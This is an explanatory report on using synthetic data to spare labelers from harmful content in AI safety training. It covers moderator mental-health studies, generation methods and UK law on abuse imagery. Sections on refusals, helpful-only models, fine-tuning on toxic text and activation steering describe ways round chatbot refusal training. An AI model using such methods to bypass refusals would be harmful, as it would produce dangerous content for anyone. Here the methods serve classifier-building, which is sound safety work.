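# Replacing human exposure to harmful content with synthetic data in safety training

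## What human labelers see, and what it does to them

Companies that run chatbots and social media platforms train AI systems to recognize harmful material and refuse requests for it. This training requires examples, such as threats, accounts of abuse and instructions for making weapons. Traditionally, people have collected or written these examples, read or watched each one, and marked whether and how it breaks a rule. People paid to do this marking are called labelers. Content moderators do much the same job on live platforms, where they also decide whether a post stays up. Language models can now write and label examples and attack the system being tested, and developers have begun to give them this work. Training examples written by a model are called synthetic data. Developers hope that safeguards will work just as well on real content while fewer people have to look at the worst of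 it.

### Classifiers, refusals and the people who supply both

A safety classifier, or guard model, reads a text, an image or a whole conversation and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold and either blocks whatever scores above it or sends it to a person. A classifier can screen the requests a chatbot receives, the answers it gives, or the raw text a developer plans to use to train the next model.

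Refusal training changes the chatbot itself. Developers show it harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, or reward it for declining, until it declines without outside help. An operator can replace a classifier or change its threshold without altering the chatbot, but refusal behavior is stored in the chatbot's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), mixed in with everything else it has learned. Classifiers and refusal training also need somewhat different data. A classifier that screens answers must be trained on harmful answers, while refusal training can do without them, using harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Both need harmless examples that look harmful, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process, or they will block too much.

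A person can meet harmful material at six points along the way:

1. Someone collects real examples from platforms, forums or user reports, and has to look at them to know what they are.
2. Someone writes the examples that collecting did not turn up, which means imagining the abuse or the request in detail.
3. Labelers read or watch each example and assign it a category. Often several people label the same one, so that developers can see where they disagree.
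4. Raters compare two answers that a model gave to the same harmful prompt and pick the better one. The worse one may be exactly what the model should never have written.
5. Attackers, known as red-teamers, try to get harmful output from the system, and read what comes back when they succeed.
6. Reviewers check the result. They go through the cases where the classifier and the labelers disagree, and they build the test set.

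The test set consists of gold labels, which people assigned and developers treat as the correct answers. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful messages and 900 harmless ones, and the classifier flags 80 of the harmful messages and 18 of the harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Share of the harmful messages that the classifier flags | 80 of 100 = 80% |
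| Precision | Share of the flagged messages that are harmful | 80 of 98 = 82% |
| False positive rate | Share of the harmless messages that the classifier flags | 18 of 900 = 2% |

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too. Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare classifiers without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.81 here.

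Precision depends heavily on how common harmful messages are. Suppose the same classifier screens 100,000 live messages, of which only 100 are harmful. It still catches 80 of those, but a 2% false positive rate now produces 1,998 false alarms, and precision falls below 4%. High precision on a test set rich in harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision in live use. Calculating any of these figures also requires gold labels, which people produced by reading the messages.

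### Two kinds of material and three substitutions

Harmful material includes disturbing content and hazardous information. Disturbing content, such as gore, child abuse, torture and threats, can hurt the person who views it. Hazardous information is dangerous because of what it lets someone do. A synthesis route for a nerve agent is dull chemistry, and a labeler could read such documents all week without distress. Some material is both, such as a graphic account of a suicide that also explains the method.

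The case for synthetic data depends on the kind of harmful content. With disturbing content, the purpose is to spare people, and generated examples do that as long as nobody has to read them. Hazardous information poses little risk to the reader's mental health, but developers have other reasons to use a model, such as the shortage of real examples and of experts who can judge them. Generating hazardous information also creates a risk that generating gore does not, because someone could use an accurate synthetic weapons recipe to build a weapon.

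Developers also mean at least three different things when they say that a model has replaced people. A model (the generator) may write examples that people used to collect or write. A judge model may decide, instead of a human labeler, which category an example belongs to or which of two answers is better. Or, in automated red-teaming, a model may search, instead of a human attacker, for inputs that make another model produce harmful output.

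Synthetic data and judge models spare different people. Synthetic data spares the people who would otherwise collect real content, but if a labeler has to check each of ten thousand generated graphic stories, the labeler still reads all of them. It may not help much that the stories are invented, since people who evaluate AI systems may not know that the material is generated, as Gonzalez and Matias (2024) point out in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*. A judge model spares the labeler even when the content is real, but someone still has to collect that content.

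### OpenAI and Sama

The best-known case of people reading harmful text to make a chatbot safer predates ChatGPT's release. Perrigo's TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), reported that OpenAI had hired workers in Kenya through Sama, a San Francisco-based outsourcing firm. OpenAI wanted a detector for toxic language and took its method from social media companies. According to TIME, a model given labeled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse can learn to detect them elsewhere.

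The examples came from the internet and described child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide, torture, self-harm and incest. The lowest-paid labelers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had helped build a tool that tags problematic content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023).

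One labeler quoted in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage that depicted bestiality in front of a child. "That was torture," the worker said, adding that thinking through such scenes left them disturbed by the end of each week. One account can't establish how many labelers were affected, but it does show that text alone can cause such distress. This matters because most chatbot safeguards train on text.

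This kind of work has continued since the contract ended. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyan workers still doing underpaid work for AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and organizing through the Data Labelers Association. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, also lists low wages, unpaid training time and a lack of mental health protections among the working conditions of data workers in the United States.

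### How common the distress is

Nearly all the measured evidence comes from platform moderators, who see video and images as well as text. None of the three main surveys was designed to sample people who label text for chatbots, so applying the results to them requires some inference.

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators across Africa and interviewed 15 of them. On the CORE-10, a ten-question scale of psychological distress over the past week, 74 of the 134 (55%) scored in the moderate-to-severe or severe range, which starts at about 20 points. Among the 49 who had moderated for Meta, the share was 78%.

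The paper gives 47% for TikTok, but its own counts give 38%. Those categories included 14 of 44 current TikTok moderators and 16 of 34 former ones, or 30 of 78 in total. The 47% applies only to the former moderators. The gap between TikTok and Meta is also not a fair comparison of the companies. Every Meta respondent had already left the job, because the researchers feared that current Meta moderators would come under scrutiny for taking part. Once the researchers controlled for employment, exposure and other factors, the difference between the platforms nearly disappeared (0.6 points, p = 0.70).

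An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024), collected 167 complete responses, mostly from Europe. It found 53% above the clinical cut-off on the same scale, close to the later survey's 55%. But the earlier survey set its cut-off at 11 points, so the two percentages describe quite different levels of distress.

A high questionnaire score is also not a diagnosis, and only one of the studies checked for diagnoses. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors and were recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. On average, they reported 13 intrusive memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

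The researchers then studied a smaller group in the Seattle area, made up of 19 moderators and 26 people who did data labeling or technical support and did not expect to see distressing material. Trained interviewers gave everyone in this group a full diagnostic interview.

| Result in the US sample | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 5 | 4 |
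| PTSD, by interview | 1 | 0 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 3 | 0 |
| Past major depression, by interview | 11 | 7 |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, by questionnaire | 17 | 13 |
| Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire | 2 | 10 |

The survey indicated five probable cases of PTSD among the moderators, but clinical interviews found only one. If the ratio is similar elsewhere, surveys greatly overstate how many moderators have PTSD, though people can suffer a good deal without meeting the criteria. The interviewers did rate the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly worse than the comparison group's. Three months later, that difference remained, but the difference in depression had disappeared.

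The paper's most quotable result, that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, is based on three people. Gauthier and colleagues report p = 0.04 for it, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to counts this small, gives about 0.07. They had no measurements from before anyone started the job, so some of the past depression may have occurred before then. They say the study cannot show that moderation causes illness. Microsoft funded the work and, according to the paper, had no part in its design or analysis.

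### Whether exposure is the cause

If the content itself causes harm, people who see more of it should be worse off. Spence and colleagues found that moderators who saw distressing material daily scored higher on scales of distress and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from other people's suffering) than those who saw it less than once a month.

The link then stopped being statistically significant when the researchers controlled for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, whether anyone told them how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't be used to distinguish between two explanations. The workplace may matter more than the content. Or distress itself may make people withdraw from colleagues and feel guilty about breaks, in which case controlling for those answers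 hides a real effect of the content.

Gauthier and colleagues found no significant relation between the hours per day moderators spent on distressing content and the severity of their PTSD or depression. But most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, probably because employers cap it, and an effect is hard to detect when exposure varies so little. A poorer workplace culture was associated with worse depression in both samples.

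In the African survey, more frequent exposure was still associated with more distress after Abdelkadir and colleagues controlled for length of service, employment and other factors. With those controls, each step on a seven-step scale, from rarely to multiple times a day, corresponded to 0.9 more points of distress. The difference between the two ends of the scale was 5.4 points, on a measure where the average was 21.9. Distress therefore rose with frequency of exposure in two of the three surveys, although in one of them the association disappeared once workplace factors were added to the model. The third survey was poorly suited to detecting an association. Exposure very probably affects distress, but how much is still unclear.

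On TikTok, where the researchers could compare current and former moderators, those who had left averaged 21.1 points and those still working averaged 17.2. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of lasting trauma. Their interviews support this interpretation, as former moderators described flashbacks, fear of strangers and distance from their own children. But the difference may also arise because the people who suffer most leave first.

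In the paper's regression, current moderators scored 3.7 points lower on distress than former moderators who had no job, and former moderators with other work scored 4.1 points lower. This suggests that the excess distress was among former moderators without work, since those who had found other jobs were doing about as well as people still moderating. Unemployment may have made the jobless group worse, or their condition may have kept them from working.

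### Conditions other than the content

The 15 interviews are mostly about working conditions rather than the content itself. Recruiters had advertised the jobs as "customer service" or "translation", and several moderators learned what the work was only once training began. Many had moved to another country for the job, then found their employer had let their work permits lapse. One described being afraid of every police officer, and others could not travel home to see their families. Managers tracked how constantly each person used the system, so a moderator with an empty queue kept refreshing it to look busy. Non-disclosure agreements stopped people from talking about any of this.

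All the interviewees said the counseling their companies offered was ineffective, mainly because they believed that what they told counselors reached management. One moderator calculated that the two therapists on a shift of more than 200 people could see at most 42 of them a day.

Similar complaints come from Europe. El Salto's *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026) reports that moderators in Barcelona were told they would be tracking fake news, then spent years working in secrecy, watching the worst content on social media. In Nairobi, the dispute over who is responsible for the harm to Meta's moderators was still going on in November 2026, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

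It is hard to establish how far pay and management explain the bad results from Africa. Abdelkadir and colleagues compare their average of 21.9 with 10.7 in a survey of 160 moderators from Asia, Europe and the Americas, and they attribute much of the gap to working conditions and weak labor protection. But the samples also differ in how moderators were recruited. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through moderators' own online groups, many of them close to the union, and concede that this may have skewed their sample. The other survey drew on a technology company's pool of moderators.

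The psychological scales used to measure these effects may also not suit moderators. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 papers that test scales in related jobs and chose 12 scales that might suit people who review harmful content. Most of these come from work with therapists, nurses or social workers. They include items about helping clients, but a moderator who reviews hundreds of videos a shift has no clients and cannot help the people in the videos. Few of the scales have been tested in the languages and countries where moderators work, and Gonzalez and Matias strongly advise against using such scales to compare countries. The CORE-10 is not among their 12. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite evidence that a longer version of it works acceptably in Kenya, but their respondents came from 12 countries.

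### What synthetic data can relieve

Less exposure should help, and moderators ask for it. One moderator whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed said that some items "should not be handled by human beings at all" and that software should deal with them. Another doubted that anyone could rely entirely on AI, and wanted a small team with longer breaks to handle the rest. Gauthier and colleagues expect red-teamers to face the same risks, so replacing human red-teamers may also protect some people.

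A company could use a generator or a judge model to halve the disturbing material its labelers see without resolving their complaints about wages, work permits or a counselor who talks to management. Limits on hours and better-designed screens also reduce exposure, but they don't address these complaints either.

When a model entirely replaces a labeler, the labeler stops seeing the material but also stops earning. In the African regression, former moderators with and without other work differed by 4.1 points, compared with 5.4 points between the lowest and highest frequency of exposure. Neither difference proves a cause, but they are close enough that losing the job can't be counted as a clear gain for the labeler's health.

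Moderators are already losing jobs in large numbers. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes layoffs in Ireland and Spain as the platforms turn to AI and move part of the work elsewhere. In Barcelona, the contractor Telus cut 2,062 jobs in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a union has sued to annul the dismissals, which it calls retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. More than half of those dismissed had already begun legal action over pay.

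## How models are made to write harmful examples

Harmful text can be scarce even for a company with millions of users. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, someone would have to read about 5.9 million random prompts to find 1,000 hateful threats. OpenAI was building a classifier for its moderation service and could find few public datasets on self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so it had its language model GPT-3 write the first examples.

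### From a category to a training set

Generation starts with a written definition of the harmful category, including what falls just outside it. OpenAI's definition of undesired sexual content excluded medical and educational writing, and its definition of hate excluded hate speech quoted for commentary. The model has to write examples of these harmless cases too.

A model given the same instruction a thousand times tends to return the same few texts with small changes, so developers vary the instruction. OpenAI's template for self-harm had slots, filled at random, for details such as the narrator, the kind of text and the writing level. The template also had a line instructing GPT-3 to avoid the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would not learn to rely on the phrase alone. This was zero-shot prompting, meaning the prompt contained no examples. For subcategories that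 stayed rare after several rounds of collection, OpenAI used few-shot prompting, with existing harmful examples in the prompt.

Some of the generated texts are unusable. They may be refusals, off topic, or too mild to break the rule. Developers discard them using keyword searches, a judge model or human reviewers. They also remove duplicates, because a classifier that sees one phrase too often may learn the phrase instead of the category. Markov and colleagues found this problem with the phrase "all immigrants". Of the 21 training examples that contained it, 17 were hateful, and the classifier learned to flag the phrase even on its own.

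Each generated text then needs a label. The easiest method is to take the label from the prompt, so a text counts as a threat if the developer asked for a threat. OpenAI tried this with twice as many synthetic examples as it had human-labeled ones, and adding them made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels harmed a model that already had plenty of good data. The synthetic examples that did help had been labeled by people. For the rarest subcategories, people also inspected the generated texts for bias. Synthetic data therefore eased OpenAI's shortage of examples, but people still had to read generated accounts of self-harm.

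Developers can get reliable labels for free by constructing text whose label is known in advance. An early version of OpenAI's classifier flagged the words "black women" as hateful. To correct this, the researchers filled insulting sentence templates with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or a random object, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 such sentences raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hate, a measure of precision across all levels of recall, from 0.417 to 0.551. Templates work for short, formulaic insults but can't produce a convincing account of abuse.

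Finally, developers measure how varied the set is. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, use three measures. The first, MTLD, measures vocabulary within a single text and is higher the longer the text goes without repeating its words. The other two measure variety across the whole set, which is necessary because texts can each have a rich vocabulary and still all tell the same story. One is how far a compression program can shrink the set, since repetitive text compresses well, and the other is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct.

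### Refusals and softened text

The main obstacle is that developers have trained most current chatbots to decline requests for harmful text. A chatbot may also comply only partly, by writing something milder than the prompt asked for or by adding a warning. Milder text is arguably worse for the training set than a refusal, because a keyword search will catch a refusal but may miss a threat that is too mild.

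*ToxiLab* (2024) measured the problem in six families of open models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave each model a role, a task and a few examples, then calculated the share of outputs that were valid harmful examples.

| Generator | Valid political attacks | Valid hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
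| Llama-13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| Llama-7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Falcon-7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom-7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma-7B | at least 50% | refused |

The larger Llama model produced attacks on public figures about as reliably as Mistral but almost never produced usable hate speech. The failures include off-topic texts as well as refusals. Rewording the prompts helped only a little, and the generated text was often repetitive and too blunt, with little of the indirect hostility that classifiers have to catch. The percentages describe models from 2022 to 2024.

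### Other generators and real seeds

A company that trains a large model can avoid refusals by using a helpful-only model, which it has trained to follow requests but has not trained to refuse harmful ones. Such a model will write a threat without special prompting. It will do so for anyone who has access, so companies generally keep these models internal, and most outside researchers have to use other methods.

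One option is to take an open model and train it further, or fine-tune it, on real toxic text. *ToxiLab* did this with Mistral, using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless human-labeled examples. The study then trained a small classifier on both real and generated examples and tested it on held-out data. The version below learned from a mixture of hate speech, violence and sexual content.

| Category | F1 with unmodified Mistral | F1 with fine-tuned Mistral |
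| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Hate speech | 0.608 | 0.672 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.541 |

Most of the gain is in sexual content. The result for self-harm, which was not in the mixture, got slightly worse, so learning to write one kind of harmful text did not carry over to another. Fine-tuning on hate speech alone also lowered F1 on hate speech, from 0.608 to 0.590. The paper also reports that fine-tuning led to duplicated texts and overfitting, where the generator stays too close to its training examples.

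Another method leaves the generator unchanged and gives it a few real examples, called seeds, to expand. In *ToxiCraft*, Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list the themes that made each seed harmful. GPT-4 then wrote new examples from a random tenth of the seeds at a time, with randomly chosen settings for features such as tone, irony, country and year. It also invented the messages before and after some of the posts, because short posts are often ambiguous without them. It rated its own output, and the best tenth went back into the seed pool with altered themes for another round.

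The researchers took their seeds from four collections of posts, mostly tweets. They trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on the resulting data. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test data | All human labels | Simple expansion, 200 seeds | ToxiCraft, 50 seeds | ToxiCraft, 200 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
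| General hate speech | 86 | 63.2 | 62.4 | 89.0 |
| Hate and offensive posts | 58.2 | 32.6 | 15.2 | 58.9 |
| Sexism | 85 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 86.3 |
| Hate toward political opponents | 74 | 59.2 | 40.6 | 70.3 |

With 200 seeds, ToxiCraft matched or slightly beat the full set of human labels on three of the four collections. But the full sets were small, partly because Hui and colleagues had cut some of them down to imitate a shortage of data. The political collection had only about 246 harmful training examples, so the 200 seeds made up most of them.

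Some of the low scores are also hard to believe. A classifier that never flagged anything would score about 44 on the collection of hate and offensive posts, because so many of the posts are harmless. Simple expansion scored 32.6 there and ToxiCraft with 50 seeds scored 15.2, which suggests that training had some problem besides a lack of variety. The 200-seed results are therefore more informative than the size of ToxiCraft's lead.

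GPT-4 succeeded in 78.6% of its attempts at general hate speech but only 52.2% of its attempts at political hate. Hui and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had tuned the model to be careful about politics. In *ToxiLab*, political attacks were the easy category for most of the open models, so which categories have too few examples depends on the model used to generate them.

### Activation steering

Activation steering changes what a model writes by altering its internal calculations instead of its instructions. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector *h*, a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Steering researchers assume that a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these vectors, so pushing *h* in that direction should make the text more toxic.

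To find the direction, researchers collect *N* pairs of texts, one showing the concept (*x*⁺) and one not (*x*⁻). They run all of them through the model, record the hidden state at the last word, and take the average difference:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*xᵢ*⁺) − *h*(*xᵢ*⁻)]

Whatever the two groups share, such as grammar or common subjects, mostly cancels out. While the model writes, the researchers replace each new hidden state with a shifted one:

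*h* ← *h* + λ*v*

The number λ sets how strongly *v* is applied. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If toxic texts average (3, 1) and civil texts average (1, 1), then *v* = (2, 0). With λ = 0.5, adding λ*v* to a hidden state of (1, 4) gives (2, 4).

A larger λ generally makes the text fit the concept better, but it also makes it less coherent and less varied. Deshpande and colleagues measured this effect but did not settle its cause. A likely reason is that the push is the same for every prompt, while the original *h* holds information about the text's topic and which word should come next. For example, two prompts with hidden states (1, 4) and (1, −4) point 152 degrees apart. With λ = 10 they become (21, 4) and (21, −4), only 22 degrees apart. The model now has nearly the same input for both, so it writes similar things. These hidden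 states are also unlike any that occurred in training, so the sentences start to break down.

Stronger steering reduced variety across the whole set more sharply than variety within single texts. It also usually made the texts shorter with the smaller of the two generators and longer with the larger one, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognize length instead of harm.

### Steering compared with prompting

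Deshpande and colleagues tested four concepts: toxicity, hallucination (made-up facts), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unfaithfulness (contradicting or going beyond a source document). Their generators were the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. They calculated *v* in four ways: as the mean difference above, as that difference rescaled to length 1, as the weights of a simple classifier fitted to the hidden states, and with recursive feature machines, a more elaborate learning method. They calculated each vector from 128 pairs of examples.

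The smaller generator balanced concept, coherence and variety better, so the researchers used only its text to train classifiers. For each concept, they replaced every harmful example in the original training set with a generated one and kept the harmless examples. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B as the classifier and tested it on the original test data, which contained no steered text. For comparison, they trained one classifier per concept on the original training set and another on text the same generator wrote when prompted to produce harmful content.

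The table gives the AUROC on the test data. The last column shows the steering setting that scored best on separate validation data, which is the one a developer would pick without seeing the test results.

| Concept | Original data | Prompted text | Best steered text | Steered text chosen on validation data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.687 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.771 |
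| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.814 |

The best steered text beat prompted text on three of the four concepts. But it was the best of 28 attempts per concept, compared with one for prompting, and the lead on hallucination was only 0.002. When the setting is chosen on validation data, that lead disappears and steering wins on two concepts. Most settings did worse than prompting. Of the 112 runs that steered every layer, 29 beat prompting, 19 of them on unfaithfulness. The paper reports 12 more wins among 24 runs that steered a single layer, for a total of 41 out of 136, but its table of single-layer results shows 11.

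Toxicity is the only one of the four that might distress a labeler, and steering never beat prompting on it. Both produced much worse training data than the original examples. A classifier trained on the original examples ranked a toxic and a non-toxic text in the wrong order about 7% of the time, compared with 16% for one trained on prompted text. The researchers counted a text as toxic if its toxicity score was at or above the 60th percentile, so many of the examples were probably mild. How well steering would work for graphic material is unknown.

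A developer can't simply turn λ up until every text fits the concept, because on sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the settings that expressed the concept most strongly tended to produce worse classifiers. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing the setting with the highest harmonic mean of concept, coherence and variety, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A single low score lowers the harmonic mean more than the ordinary average. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the harmonic mean is 0.25. The evidence for this rule is modest. On unfaithfulness, including variety in the mean raised its correlation with classifier performance from −0.05 to between 0.10 and 0.27, over 28 runs. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.62 to 0.65, in the single-layer runs.

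The researchers replaced the real harmful examples with generated ones because mixing the two hid differences in the quality of the generated text. When the real examples stayed in the training set, even poor steered text produced a classifier about as good as the original. A developer who already has enough real data may therefore see little benefit from steering, and may not notice if the generated text is bad.

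All of these methods except the helpful-only model still start from real examples. Steering used 228 harmful texts per concept, 128 for the vector and 100 for tuning. ToxiCraft used up to 200 seeds and *ToxiLab* used 3,000 harmful texts. People had to find and label these examples, but the number needed no longer has to grow with the size of the training set.

### Child sexual abuse images

For child sexual abuse material, the law rules out most of these methods. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that creating, possessing or distributing such images is a crime in the UK even if a model made them. A company cannot generate them to train a detector the way it can generate insults. Courts do not treat such images the same way everywhere. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts an American ruling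 with British law.

The new Act also covers the generator itself. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service made or adapted for creating these images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The section would clearly cover fine-tuning an image model on real abuse material, as *ToxiLab* fine-tuned models on toxic text. It provides defences for the security services, for the regulator Ofcom and for acts meant to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A company building a detector might try to use the crime-prevention defence, but it would have to prove its purpose in court, and making the images is a separate crime.

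The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only some provisions took effect on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In July the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force.

Developers have a related problem with testing, since checking whether an image model can produce abuse images may mean producing one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting technology firms and child safety charities act as "authorised testers" of models before release, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported. The Act doesn't authorize any company directly. A minister must first make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorize particular testers under strict safeguards, according to the Lords debate in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). It is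 unclear whether any tester yet has permission. According to the factsheet, the purpose is to find out what models can do, which is different from producing training data.

Such tests are still necessary after unsafe images are removed from a model's training data. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained image models on data containing varying proportions of violent, sexual and other unsafe images. After they removed every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's outputs on a set of mostly adversarial prompts were still unsafe. They did not study child abuse imagery, but a model can evidently combine harmless elements into something that was not in its training data.

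Detecting known images does not require generated examples. Software calculates a short code, or hash, from each uploaded image and compares it with the hashes of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers this service to small businesses as *Image Intercept*. UK police keep a database of millions of confirmed files, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. The officer receives an alert without seeing the image, so hash matching also spares people from viewing the same material again.

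Hash matching misses anything new, and AI tools make new material easy to produce. According to the factsheet, the charity identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from an implied 13 the year before. In November 2026 Ofcom finalized rules that would extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Large platforms would also have to look for previously unseen abuse images, though only in publicly shared content. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to Martin (2026) in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*.

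Detecting previously unseen abuse images requires a classifier, and there are two main ways to build one without generating such images. Developers can train it on confirmed material inside an organization that is legally allowed to hold it. Or they can combine two detectors trained on lawful images, one that recognizes sexual content involving adults and one that estimates age, and flag images where both results point to abuse. The second method keeps abuse images out of training, but an authorized organization still has to test the classifier on real ones to measure how well it works.

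## How classifiers trained on synthetic examples do on real content

The distribution gap is the difference between the examples a classifier was trained on and the content it is used on. Every classifier has one, because slang and platforms change after developers collect their data. Synthetic training data can widen it, since the threats and insults that models write may differ from the ones people write. In comparisons on human-written text, classifiers trained only on synthetic text usually do worse than classifiers trained on plenty of human-labeled examples. The shortfall can be a few points, or large enough that the classifier is hardly better than none.

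### Wrong proportions and missing regions

A synthetic set may lack some kinds of real messages, or it may include every kind but in the wrong proportions. For example, coded insults, which avoid openly offensive words, might make up 20% of the real messages but only 4% of the synthetic ones. A classifier that gets half of the coded insults wrong and everything else right would then have an error rate of 2% on the synthetic messages and 10% on the real ones.

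More generally, let *P*(*x*) be the share of real messages that are of kind *x*, *Q*(*x*) the share of synthetic messages of that kind, and *e*(*x*) the classifier's error rate on them. Then

real error = Σ *P*(*x*) *e*(*x*) = Σ [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] *Q*(*x*) *e*(*x*) ≤ *r* × synthetic error

where *r* is the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). In the example *r* is 5, so the real error can be at most five times the synthetic error, and a developer who pushes the synthetic error low enough also brings down the real one. But if the synthetic set has no coded insults, *Q*(*x*) is zero for them and the limit disappears. The classifier could then get every coded insult wrong, for a real error of 20%, without making a single mistake on the synthetic messages.

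*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves more general versions of both results. When *r* is finite, adding synthetic data reduces error on real examples at the same rate as adding real data would, up to a constant factor. When regions are missing from the synthetic data, no amount of it can rule out a classifier that is nearly perfect on synthetic examples and wrong on everything in the missing region. This holds even if every real example has a synthetic one very close to it, because two sets can lie close together without overlapping. Even then, the paper proves a guarantee for classifiers that can't change their answer abruptly between similar examples, but that guarantee weakens as more real examples fall far from any synthetic one.

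They also used 32,200 generated counterparts of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, to deliberately make a classifier with an error rate of at most 0.5% on the generated images and 99.25% on the real ones. But among classifiers trained in the ordinary way, those that did better on generated images also tended to do better on real ones. A synthetic test can therefore help a developer rank classifiers, but it can't show how often they will fail in use.

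The proofs assume that one rule determines the labels of both real and synthetic examples. This assumption can fail when synthetic text gets its labels from the prompt, because generators don't always follow the prompt.

### Cyberbullying: generated messages and generated labels

*Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025) lets readers compare how much synthetic text and labels assigned by a model each hurt a classifier's performance. The researchers wanted a cyberbullying classifier small enough to run on a child's phone. Real messages between children are hard to obtain, so they used an English version of 2,192 messages from WhatsApp groups in which Italian students had acted out four bullying situations. Experts had labeled each message.

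The researchers trained BERT on real messages labeled by humans, the same messages labeled by a large language model, or messages generated by a large language model. To generate messages, they gave the model one of the same four situations and asked for a conversation of at least 100 messages among a victim, two bullies and their supporters. They repeated each training run at least 45 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

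All versions were tested on the same 439 human-labeled messages. Since 306 of these are harmless, a classifier that labels every message "no harm" is right 69.7% of the time. The table also gives macro F1, which penalizes a classifier that ignores the rarer class.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (always "no harm") | 69.7% | 41.1 |
| Real messages, human labels | 81.5% | 77.0 |
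| Real messages, labels from Llama 3.3 | 79.1% | 73.5 |
| Messages written by Llama | 75.8% | 67.0 |
| Messages written by GPT-4o | 70.4% | 45.2 |
| Messages written by Grok 2 | 54.2% | 53.7 |

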